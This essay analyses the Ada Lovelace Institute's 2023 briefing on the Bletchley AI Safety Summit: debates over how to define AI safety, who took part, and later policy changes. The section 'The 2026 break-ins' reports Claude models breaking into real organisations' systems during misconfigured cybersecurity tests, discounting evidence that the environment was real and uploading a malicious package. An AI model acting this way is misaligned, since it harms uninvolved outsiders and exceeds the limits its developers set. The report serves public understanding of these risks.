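# The Ada Lovelace Institute's "Seizing the AI moment" briefing and the Bletchley AI Safety Summit

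## The briefing and the summit it addressed

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting about the risks of artificial intelligence, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Allied codebreakers worked during the Second World War. On 7 September, Matt Davies and Michael Birtwistle (2023), policy specialists at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, a briefing on how to make the summit succeed. They asked the government to take a broad view of what "AI safety" covers, to involve the people AI affects, and to follow any promises from AI companies with law.

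### The institute and its advice

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on social policy, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 with eight other bodies, including the Royal Society, the British Academy, The Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. The government later chose these four bodies as its partners for the official pre-summit events, so the institute's advice came from well inside British policy circles. The foundation funds the institute, which also receives some other grants. The institute's stated mission is to make data and AI work for people and society, which it takes to include sharing the benefits justly.

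Davies came from the Open Data Institute's policy team and has also worked for the Labour Party, including as an adviser to Shadow Cabinet members. Birtwistle, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director for law and policy, had led work on regulation at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body.

The Ada Lovelace Institute lists "Seizing the AI moment" as a ten-minute read, and its staff call it a blog post on the institute's *Law & Policy* page. Davies and Birtwistle report no new data. They argue from examples and from the institute's earlier research, which they mostly mention in general terms, so readers have to consult the earlier reports to check a claim. The institute published its formal policy briefing for the summit in October. The institute's *Mission critical* (2023) surveys the purposes of British regulators of medicines, food, finance, transport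 and energy, and what AI regulation might borrow from them. Staff used it in discussions with policymakers, including Peter Kyle, then Labour's spokesman on science and technology.

### The summit and its vocabulary

Ministers had announced the summit in June. On 4 September, three days before the briefing, the UK Government published five objectives:

- to reach a common understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of why they call for action
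- to set up a process for countries to keep working together on frontier AI safety
- to settle what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer
- to find topics for joint safety research, such as ways to evaluate what models can do and new technical standards
- to show how safe development would let AI do good around the world.

Three of the summit's five objectives name frontier AI. When Davies and Birtwistle summarised the objectives, they wrote of a shared understanding of "AI risks" in general, which is broader than the government's wording. They had still noticed the emphasis on frontier AI, because they go on to object to it.

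The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction with a glossary, first appeared on 25 September, too late for Davies and Birtwistle to use. It defines *frontier AI* as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition sets no fixed threshold, so a model can drop out of the category when newer ones overtake it.

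Developers train a *foundation model* on broad data at large scale so that they or others can adapt it to many uses. GPT-4, which then powered ChatGPT, is the standard example from that year. Most frontier models are foundation models, but many foundation models are far less capable. *Narrow AI*, such as a program that only ranks job applications, performs one task or a small set of tasks, and what it learns does not automatically carry over to others.

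The government focused the summit on frontier AI, and on the few narrow systems that might have dangerous capabilities, because of two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using AI to help carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct it.

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society came to Bletchley Park, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a minister listed the main outputs: the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments signed; a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; an agreement on testing frontier models before and after release; the launch of the UK's AI Safety Institute;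 and plans for further summits hosted by South Korea and France.

### Four types of harm

Davies and Birtwistle start from the observation that "AI safety" has no established meaning. They offer four categories, as one way among several of sorting what can go wrong:

- Accidental harm comes from a system that fails or acts in a way nobody anticipated. Their examples are self-driving car crashes and discrimination in the sifting of job applications.
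- Misuse harm comes from people who use a system maliciously, for instance to generate misinformation with ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney.
- Supply chain harm comes from the making of AI. Poor labour practices belong here, as do environmental damage and the improper use of personal data or protected intellectual property.
- Structural harm comes from AI changing social, political or economic systems. They name market concentration, unequal access to AI, and the combined effect of misinformation on democratic institutions.

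The scheme groups harms by how they arise and does not rank them. One technology can fall under several headings. For example, a single fake video of a candidate is misuse, while many such videos that erode trust in elections are a structural harm. Loss of control, one of the government's two priorities, has no heading of its own. It would presumably count as an accidental harm, like the car crash, though many of the people who worry about loss of control would find that classification odd.

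The institute had used nearly the same four categories two months earlier in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a report that Davies wrote with contributions from Birtwistle and their colleague Octavia Reeve. That report called supply chain harms "upstream" harms and gave the way automation might alter jobs as one example of structural harm. The September briefing listed market concentration as a structural harm, but not changes to jobs. Davies and Birtwistle instead put mass unemployment among the harms that are difficult or impossible to prove, alongside claims that powerful AI might threaten humanity's existence.

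### Five recommendations

The advice itself comes in five parts, in this order:

1. Aim for a broad definition of AI safety, one with room for all four types of harm.
2. Keep a wide variety of AI systems in scope, including existing ones with abilities far behind the frontier.
3. Put affected people and communities at the centre. In practice this means involving consumer groups, trade unions and organisations that represent marginalised people, particularly in the Global South.
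4. Secure concrete interim commitments from AI developers, then follow them with legislation that carries strong penalties.
5. Build towards long-term solutions that shift power over AI towards people and communities.

The government could have acted on the first four before, during or soon after the summit. The fifth concerns long-term work and is the least developed. Davies and Birtwistle mention three policies it might include. Governments could use competition policy against dominant companies and widen access to models and data. Countries could collaborate on public institutions that develop AI to benefit society or research its safety. International regulatory bodies could give affected communities a real say in their work. Davies and Birtwistle give no timetable or cost for any of this, and they concede that the ideal might seem distant from the AI industry of 2023. They present the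 summit as the first step in a project that would take many years.

In July the institute had been more specific and more cautious about public AI development. It wanted any large public investment to meet a high standard, and it doubted that a state-funded rival to GPT-4 would be worth the money. It saw more promise in things the market was neglecting, such as recommendation algorithms for public services and data tools for local councils.

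### What the institute had already asked of domestic law

Much of the September advice adapts, for an international meeting, what the institute had told the British government on 18 July in *Regulating AI in the UK*. That report responded to a March 2023 white paper, a formal statement of policy plans. The government planned for existing regulators, such as those for finance and medicines, to apply five principles to AI in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to contest decisions and obtain redress. At first, no law would require them to do so.

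The Ada Lovelace Institute assessed this plan on coverage (whether the principles would reach the whole economy), capability (whether regulators and watchdog groups had the powers, skills and money to apply them) and urgency (whether protection would arrive before risky systems became entrenched). It saw serious gaps in all three and made 18 recommendations.

The institute provided a kind of evidence here that the September text lacks. It commissioned the law firm AWO to work through three imagined cases, assuming that the government's plans went ahead and that a pending data protection bill passed as drafted. In the first, an employer uses AI to manage shifts. In the second, a lender analyses biometric data (measurements of the body or face) as part of a mortgage application. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions runs a chatbot that advises people applying for benefits.

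The mortgage applicant had the best protection, with a strong financial regulator and a free ombudsman service. AWO thought a regulator was unlikely to prevent the harm to the worker, and that it would be impractical for the worker to enforce their existing rights. A regulator was very unlikely to prevent the harm from the chatbot, though the claimant would have a workable way to complain afterwards. Three hypothetical cases cannot establish how common such harms are, but they support the institute's point about coverage, because legal protection depended heavily on the sector in which the harm occurred.

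The institute could also cite a nationally representative survey it ran with The Alan Turing Institute, in which 62% of respondents said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI.

Several of the 18 recommendations were purely domestic. The institute wanted a legal duty on regulators to take the five principles into account, clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, and a pilot of an AI ombudsman to help people with complaints. It also wanted much more money for regulators, and noted that annual budgets for regulation in fields like civil aviation and nuclear power are tens of millions of pounds or more.

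Other recommendations were close to the advice that followed in September. One was that the summit should adopt a broad definition of safety and hear from people other than governments and large companies. Another was to create formal, funded channels for civil society groups to contribute to the summit and to regulation generally, because many cannot afford to take part unpaid.

A third dealt with reporting by the developers of foundation models. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the shorter version of the report, developers might have to notify the government when they begin a large training run, and should also provide access to training data, internal audit results, and supply chain information. The institute suggested starting with voluntary arrangements, moving quickly to contracts, and ending with enforceable law. Davies and Birtwistle proposed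 the same sequence for the summit.

The institute had also argued that international agreements were unlikely to make AI safer unless strong national law backed them, because it is national law that changes companies' incentives. On that view, Britain's credibility as host depended on the laws it was prepared to pass at home.

In July the institute wrote that the summit would succeed if it secured concrete commitments from governments and industry. By September Davies and Birtwistle had set a harder test, tangible change in how people develop, deploy and use AI across the world. Nobody could have measured that in November 2023, and it would be unfair to judge a two-day meeting by the long-term proposals. The rest of the advice comes down to three answerable questions: whether the summit covered mainly frontier AI or the full range of systems and harms, how much of what the companies promised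 became binding in law, and who took part. On participation, the institute itself signed CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), a joint statement objecting that the organisers had invited only a small subset of civil society.

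## Deciding which harms count as AI safety

"AI safety" had no settled meaning, so the British government could choose a definition for its summit, and that choice would shape what delegates discussed. Davies and Birtwistle wanted the summit to cover all four of their types of harm, but ministers chose to focus on misuse and loss of control.

### The argument for a broad definition

Davies and Birtwistle begin by arguing that safety in medicine, air travel and food covers public trust and the protection of things people value, including whether food will stay affordable. The food example is unconvincing. In *Mission critical*, the Ada Lovelace Institute quoted the aims of the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, which list high safety standards, value for money for passengers, environmental impact and security as separate items. The comparison with other industries supports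 regulating AI for many purposes, but it is weaker evidence that all those purposes should be called "safety".

"Seizing the AI moment" says that researchers had already documented biased AI systems, while nobody could prove claims about human extinction. It warns that a definition of AI safety built mainly on extreme risks would leave every existing system outside international governance and direct attention and money only to challenges that "remain speculative".

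They also distrust the word "frontier". There was no agreed test for whether a model counted, and some people in the industry claimed that no model then in use qualified. The frontier also keeps moving, which makes it a poor target for regulation. This is a strong objection to writing the term into law, because companies have to know whether a law applies to them, but a weaker one to using it for the agenda of a two-day meeting.

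The briefing's most important claim is that risk depends on where people use a system as well as on its technical ability. An old, unimpressive program can do unexpected damage in a new setting, especially if nobody has tested it there or consulted the people it will affect. A definition of AI safety that covers only whether a system works reliably in the laboratory would therefore miss many harms and their causes.

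Finally, they argue that no one has to choose between kinds of risk, because testing before release, clearer accountability for the companies involved and public participation in decisions would help with many of them.

Three days later, the Future of Life Institute, whose priorities were very different, lent this last point some support. The nonprofit focuses on catastrophic and existential risks, and in March it had called for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. Its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) asked for mandatory independent audits of potentially dangerous systems before release, and for national agencies that could enforce the rules. It also proposed a session on existing large-scale harms. Its examples were Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically raised false debts against welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare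 benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Both involved simple algorithms, far less advanced than frontier AI.

The two organisations agreed more on the power to demand tests before release than on the tests themselves. The Future of Life Institute wanted auditors to look for dangerous capabilities, controllability and ethical alignment. A test of whether a model can help someone build a pathogen does not measure how fairly an employer's software treats women's CVs. The Future of Life Institute also urged the government to keep autonomous weapons off the agenda, because countries were already discussing a treaty elsewhere and too many topics could hold up progress.

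### The case for a narrow focus

The government reasoned in much the same way about bias. Its introduction to the summit defined AI safety about as broadly as the institute did, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological or economic. But it limited the summit's agenda to misuse and loss of control, because officials thought these harms were most likely to arise at the frontier and urgently needed an international conversation.

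The UK government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other processes. These were the international efforts of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and domestic work under the white paper on AI regulation. The government said this was not meant to minimise such harms, and that the summit should complement existing work without duplicating it.

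The summit's focus included some existing systems. The best models of the day counted as frontier AI, and the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. The paper also had a section on societal harms, including bias and disruption to jobs. The focus did leave out most narrow AI, such as software for sifting job applications. Davies and Birtwistle's warning about "all existing AI systems" was therefore too strong as a forecast of the summit, though "most" would have been fair.

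Michael Frank's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, gave another reason to hold a separate meeting on frontier AI. Nine of the countries at Bletchley Park, including China, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, so the summit included them in a discussion they might otherwise have missed. But their absence from those groups also weakens the government's case for leaving bias and job losses to other forums, because the nine countries had no seat in three of the four it named.

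Advocates of work on extreme risks can also reject the demand for proof, because if people wait for conclusive evidence and a catastrophe happens, they will have no chance to correct the mistake. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, responds to critics such as the editors of *Nature*, who had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. On this view, calling a risk speculative does not settle how much effort to spend on it.

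A different objection is political. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor, asked readers to imagine that the American workplace safety regulator also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Albergotti argued that no organisation could do all of that well. Worse, if the same people dealt with both the risk of biological weapons and the ethnic diversity of AI-generated pictures, quarrels over the pictures could weaken support for the weapons work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that extinction and unfair bank loans are different problems and need different names.

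Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed the history. She said that researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had used a broad definition from the start, and that the British had narrowed it. She added that protecting young people's mental health and preventing fraud against older people had some support from both American parties.

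Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to judge that dispute using safety science, the engineering discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment. In that discipline, a safe system is commonly one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. By that standard, both systemic injustice and existential risk from AI are additions to the concept. Extinction is clearly a harm to human health, but Fearnley and Habli argue in effect that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency, which engineers did not traditionally count.

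They do not say whether the wider meaning of "safety" is better overall. It can push developers to specify which harms they have dealt with, and for whom, but it can also make the term so vague that a company can pass off an improvement in a model's general abilities as progress on safety.

Albergotti's analogy is the best argument for dividing the work, but it depends on the United States having a separate agency for discrimination at work, which lets the safety inspectors leave that problem alone. A narrow remit for one body is reasonable if another has the powers and money to handle the rest. In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute had found serious gaps in the domestic arrangements the government was relying on.

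### Six cases

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed on a text much broader than the summit's announced focus. The UK Government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Six cases show the differences.

| Case | Davies and Birtwistle's scope | Summit's announced focus | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sifting of CVs | Yes, a named example | No, left to other forums | Yes: fairness, bias mitigation and employment all appear |
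| Self-driving car crash | Yes, a named example | No | By implication: transport is among the areas where AI poses risks |
| Deepfake pornography | Yes, a named example | Doubtful: it is misuse, but unlike the attacks the government described | Partly: privacy and deceptive content appear |
| Underpaid data labelling | Yes, as a poor labour practice | No | No, apart from general references to human rights |
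| Help with a biological weapon | Yes, as misuse, though not named | Yes, central | Yes: misuse and biotechnology appear |
| Loss of control | Presumably, as an accidental harm | Yes, central | Yes, as "unintended issues of control" |

The Declaration touches on every case except the data labellers, but its signatories did not promise to treat the cases alike. On fairness, bias and privacy, they welcomed efforts in other forums and affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing the issues. They also noted "unforeseen risks" from deceptive content. "Unforeseen" is an odd word here, because deepfake pornography was already harming women in 2023. The agenda at the end covers only frontier AI, and consists of building a shared scientific understanding of its risks and making national policies based on those risks.

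This explains why two Oxford professors described the summit in opposite terms. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the Declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the summit had defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and had in effect ignored a decade of research on present harms. The Declaration's wording was as broad as Tasioulas said, but the summit still prioritised the narrow set of risks Mittelstadt described.

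The summit did discuss present harms. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries of eight roundtables held on 1 November, including one on integrating frontier AI into society. That roundtable's chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, reported that the technology posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI. It also wanted tests that included societal measures and took account of real-world use, which is close to Davies and Birtwistle's point about context.

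Another roundtable, on national policy, said that governments should address existing risks as well as emerging ones. A third, on science, called AI safety a sociotechnical challenge that also needed social scientists. These summaries of conversations did not commit any government to anything.

One widely shared criticism of the summit was made before it took place. *After the Summit*, a University of Southampton paper from December (Hawes and Hall, 2023), quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying that many people had "rejected the Summit's focus as overly narrow". The line comes from *Mission critical*, which the institute published in October. Hawes and Hall leave out the start of the sentence, in which the institute conceded that the focus had "broadened somewhat" in the preceding weeks. The institute's footnote for the claim cites one article, by Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar.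 The remark is good evidence of unease about the plans, but it is not an assessment of what happened at Bletchley Park.

### Whether extreme risks divert attention

The dispute over scope reflected a fear that talk of extinction would draw attention away from people AI was already harming. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, raised this concern in London on the first day of the summit. If a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

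*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a version of this fear. It reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

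The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February study and by 0.25 in June. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. The same headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.18 points in February, and the smaller rise in June was not statistically significant after adjustment.

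One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger June study, the difference was slightly in the other direction and not significant. Participants in all the June groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

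The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They cannot show the effect of years of such coverage, and they did not measure what governments do. People can worry about several harms at once, but money a government spends on testing for biological weapons is not available for checking welfare software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

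To prove diversion at that level, a critic would need more than evidence that both things happened together. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Critics have to show that such talk caused investment to grow, although the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and then that the investment took effort away from current harms. Hawes and Hall similarly argued that no other forum seemed about to organise cooperation on long-term risk, and that it was not obvious the summit had held back cooperation on nearer-term risks. Davies and Birtwistle's prediction about resources was therefore plausible but unproven in 2023, and the later history of Britain's institute is a better test of it than any survey.

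### How the scope changed after Bletchley

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the summit commissioned, covered more than misuse and loss of control. It listed large-scale unemployment alongside terrorism and loss of control as the worst outcomes that general-purpose AI might bring. Its contributors disagreed about how likely or close these outcomes were. Some thought such risks were decades away, while others expected severe dangers to public safety within a few years.

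The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier, but notes that some of them are already causing documented harm. The Australian Government's summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, lists malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as those to the labour market. These correspond roughly to misuse, accidental and structural harm, but supply chain harm has no heading of its own. The full report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Davies and Birtwistle had treated strong evidence as a reason to put current harms first, but because of this dilemma, evidence cannot be the only test.

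Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), by contrast, narrowed its remit. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it in 2023, its promised remit was broader than the summit's focus, ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK Government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

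Peter Kyle, by then the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected what the team had always done, and that deciding what counted as bias was not central to its work. Kyle's department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance. Kyle also said that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control was still a concern.

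The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Birtwistle was "deeply concerned". Birtwistle said the government had promised to tackle these harms through AISI and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them. Inaction on bias could also turn the public against AI. Fortune (2025) asked the government who would now monitor bias but had received no answer by publication.

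Kyle's claim of continuity is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise, although AISI may never have done much work on bias. Both sides of the dispute over how to define AI safety can cite the change as evidence. Albergotti had warned that contested social questions would make safety work politically vulnerable, and Kyle was careful to distance the institute from arguments about free speech and discrimination. Bias also lost its place in the country's best-known AI safety body, which fits Davies and Birtwistle's warning that a narrow definition would push present harms aside. For work on bias, an innovation scheme is a poor substitute for an institute with its own testing staff.

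### The 2026 break-ins

People had good reason to call loss of control speculative in 2023. The roundtable on the subject concluded that existing systems were "relatively easily controlled". They needed human prompting, usually failed when asked to plan over time, and could do little in the physical or digital world. Later models improved in all these respects, as the participants had expected.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour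 misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and people could still stop and correct the models. The incidents provide no direct evidence about extinction. But "speculative" no longer describes the whole subject, because AI agents have acted outside the limits their developers intended and intruded on others who had no part in the tests. Anyone repeating the 2023 argument today would have to separate that documented behaviour from the permanent loss of control that some researchers fear.

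The episode better supports the rest of Davies and Birtwistle's case. The break-ins fit their category of accidental harm, so a broad definition would have covered them. Their point about context also holds, because the same models would have harmed no outsiders if the testers had isolated them properly. But the government was also right to watch frontier models, because a 2023 model with the same accidental internet connection would probably have got stuck long before it broke into anything.

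## Deciding who takes part

Davies and Birtwistle thought the choice of which harms to tackle would depend on who made it. Their third recommendation was to put affected people at the centre of AI governance. To argue for it, they contrasted governing AI with breaking the Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park, a technical problem that expert cryptographers could solve with enough government backing. Governing AI, they wrote, is a *sociotechnical* problem. It involves the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself, so technical experts cannot do it alone.

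Their main reason is that AI harms fall unevenly. Deepfake pornography, which uses AI to put real people into fake sexual images, overwhelmingly hurts women. Poor labour practices in the AI supply chain mostly affect low-income workers in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Other people are unaffected or even benefit. Which harms seem most serious therefore depends on a person's position, and Davies and Birtwistle ask "safety for whom, and from what?" If governments do not hear from the people affected, they may overlook important harms or choose remedies that cause new problems.

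This argument is weaker for an engineered pandemic, one of the dangers the government had in mind. Almost everyone would be a potential victim, and no group knows more about it from experience. But the precautions could still burden some groups more than others. Restrictions on access to powerful models, for example, might hurt researchers in poorer countries more than the companies that build the models.

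Davies and Birtwistle wanted consumer groups, unions and organisations of marginalised people to take part in the summit and, later, in any institution or treaty process for governing AI, possibly with a formal role in setting or scrutinising policy. They said precedents existed, but conceded that many people thought such arrangements gave civil society too little power or had achieved little.

### A meeting of about 100 people

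The UK Government limited the summit to around 100 participants because it wanted "a small and focused discussion" among people who had already thought about the subject. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, attributed the limit to the size of the venue. In the end, about 150 people came.

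For everyone else, there were four official events in October. The Alan Turing Institute's event covered British strengths in AI safety, the British Academy's covered uses of AI for the public good, techUK's covered the opportunities and risks its industry saw, and the Royal Society's covered risks across scientific disciplines. At least one was closed to the public, since the British Academy describes its event as a private roundtable. Anyone could put questions to Clifford on X on 2 October and to Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, on LinkedIn two weeks later. Donelan also held a roundtable with civil society groups.

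The programme grew to 24 events with hundreds of participants, and the UK Government published a summary of their views on 31 October, the day before the summit. Some participants had called for a sociotechnical approach and engagement with citizens, and others had raised concerns about bias, deepfakes and job losses. The concerns in the September briefing had therefore reached officials, who wrote that the events had helped shape the discussions at Bletchley Park. But the summary came too late to alter the summit's scope. Its clearest promise was that AISI would study bias as well as extreme risks, which held only until 2025.

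### Who was on the list

The UK Government's list of confirmed attendees includes 120 organisations. Of these, 46 are under "Academia and civil society", 40 are from industry, 27 are governments other than the British one, and seven are multilateral bodies such as the United Nations. The list does not show how many people each organisation sent.

Academia and civil society thus formed the largest group, but most of the 46 were not the kind of organisation Davies and Birtwistle had in mind. Eighteen were universities or their institutes. Another ten were academies, other research institutes, publicly funded bodies, an African human rights commission created by treaty, and the research lab of the AI company Cohere. The other 18 were the kind they had in mind, though classifying the borderline cases differently would change that figure by two or three.

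These 18 included critics of current AI, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, and general think tanks, such as Brookings and RAND. At least four concentrated on extreme risks: the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Almost all were American or British, and none was a trade union or a consumer group. Kenya, India and the Philippines sent government delegations, but the list includes no organisation representing the low-paid workers the briefing described.

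The industry attendees were also heavily American. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that 20 of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States.

Some of the non-government guests chaired roundtables at the summit. The head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include large technology companies, chaired the one on national policy, and Schaake chaired the one on society.

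### Protests from outside and inside

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak that called the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. The signatories objected that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies building frontier systems helped shape the rules. They wrote of people losing their jobs because of an algorithm, being unfairly profiled for loans, and being subjected to discredited predictive policing. Kate Bell of the TUC said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people to shape AI's future.

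Amnesty International, Liberty and several large unions signed the letter. So did the International Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates have 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. Few of those members can have seen the letter, but the confederation could have spoken for workers in a way that no guest at Bletchley Park could. The Ada Lovelace Institute is not on the partial lists of signatories that the TUC and Computer Weekly published, so it may or may not have signed. The AI Now Institute did sign, although it had a place at the summit.

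The complaint that large technology companies dominated the event is hard to judge from the attendee list, where industry made up a third of the organisations. The complaint that workers were left out is much stronger, because the list included no unions.

Two days later, some of the people inside made a similar protest. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) carries the names of seven organisations and five individuals. The organisations were the institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The individuals were Alondra Nelson, Camille Francois of Columbia University, Chinasa Okolo of Brookings, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and the Mozilla Foundation, and Marietje Schaake.

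They asked governments to regulate the full range of AI risks, beginning by enforcing the laws they already had. They then set three priorities for any international effort, including new national or international institutes:

- Researchers should study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, and should ask whether AI is the right tool for the task at all.
- Research meant to guide policy should be clearly independent of industry. Regulators and researchers, not companies, should set the terms on which outside evaluators get access to data and systems.
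- Governments should not wait for more research before acting on problems they can already address. The signatories thought the evidence already justified mandatory transparency and testing.

The signatories admitted that they offered "the perspectives of a limited few", because the organisers had invited only a small part of civil society. They asked for more voices, particularly from outside the Global North. All twelve worked for research, policy or advocacy bodies, so they could not replace the missing unions and community groups.

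The most surprising signatory is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Its signature is some evidence for Davies and Birtwistle's view that people worried about different harms can want the same safeguards. The other three extreme-risk organisations did not sign.

### The AI Fringe and the People's Panel

The AI Fringe, a separate series of events, took place in London and around the country from 30 October to 3 November. Its partners included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google DeepMind and techUK. Donelan opened it with a speech at the British Library, and Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute gave a talk on defining AI safety, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*. The Fringe was much more open than the summit, but it had no formal part in the summit's decisions.

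The organisers later published *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, with separate chapters by academics, civil society and industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute edited the civil society chapter, whose contributors wanted the public to take part in government policymaking and in AISI's work. They said much of the work presented at the Fringe depended on goodwill because civil society groups lacked proper funding. Industry contributors also favoured wider participation, partly because they thought people left out of the discussion might be slower to adopt AI.

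The most unusual part of the week was the People's Panel on AI, which Connected by Data organised with support from the Ada Lovelace Institute and others. Eleven members of the public from across the country spent four days at it. They attended Fringe sessions, questioned experts, tried out generative AI tools and discussed what they had learned with professional facilitators. Most had known little about AI on the Monday. By Friday they had agreed seven recommendations:

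1. a global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the Global South
2. a British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions
3. education about AI's risks and opportunities, at school, at work and at home
4. training for people whose work AI changes, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into
5. a continuing national conversation about AI, with the panel kept in being
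6. collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs
7. openness from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when something goes wrong.

The organisers call the group representative, but eleven people can only roughly reflect a country's variety. They also acknowledge that no single group can speak for the whole public and that the members disagreed on some things. A panel like this is better for finding out what people think once they have had time to learn. A facilitator reported that several members left less afraid of AI than when they arrived, so public involvement does not necessarily increase alarm.

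The panel's demand for more participation is weaker evidence, because a group that campaigns for participation ran the panel, and people who gave up most of a week to it may think it worthwhile. The panel also did not meet the briefing's request, since its members took part as ordinary citizens rather than as victims of deepfakes or people who had worked in the AI supply chain.

### Breadth and the chance of agreement

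The best defence of the small meeting is that it produced an agreement. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the University of Oxford that the alternative to the summit had been "nothing at all", not a better event. A minister told the UK Parliament that the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration accounted for most of the world's population and economic activity.

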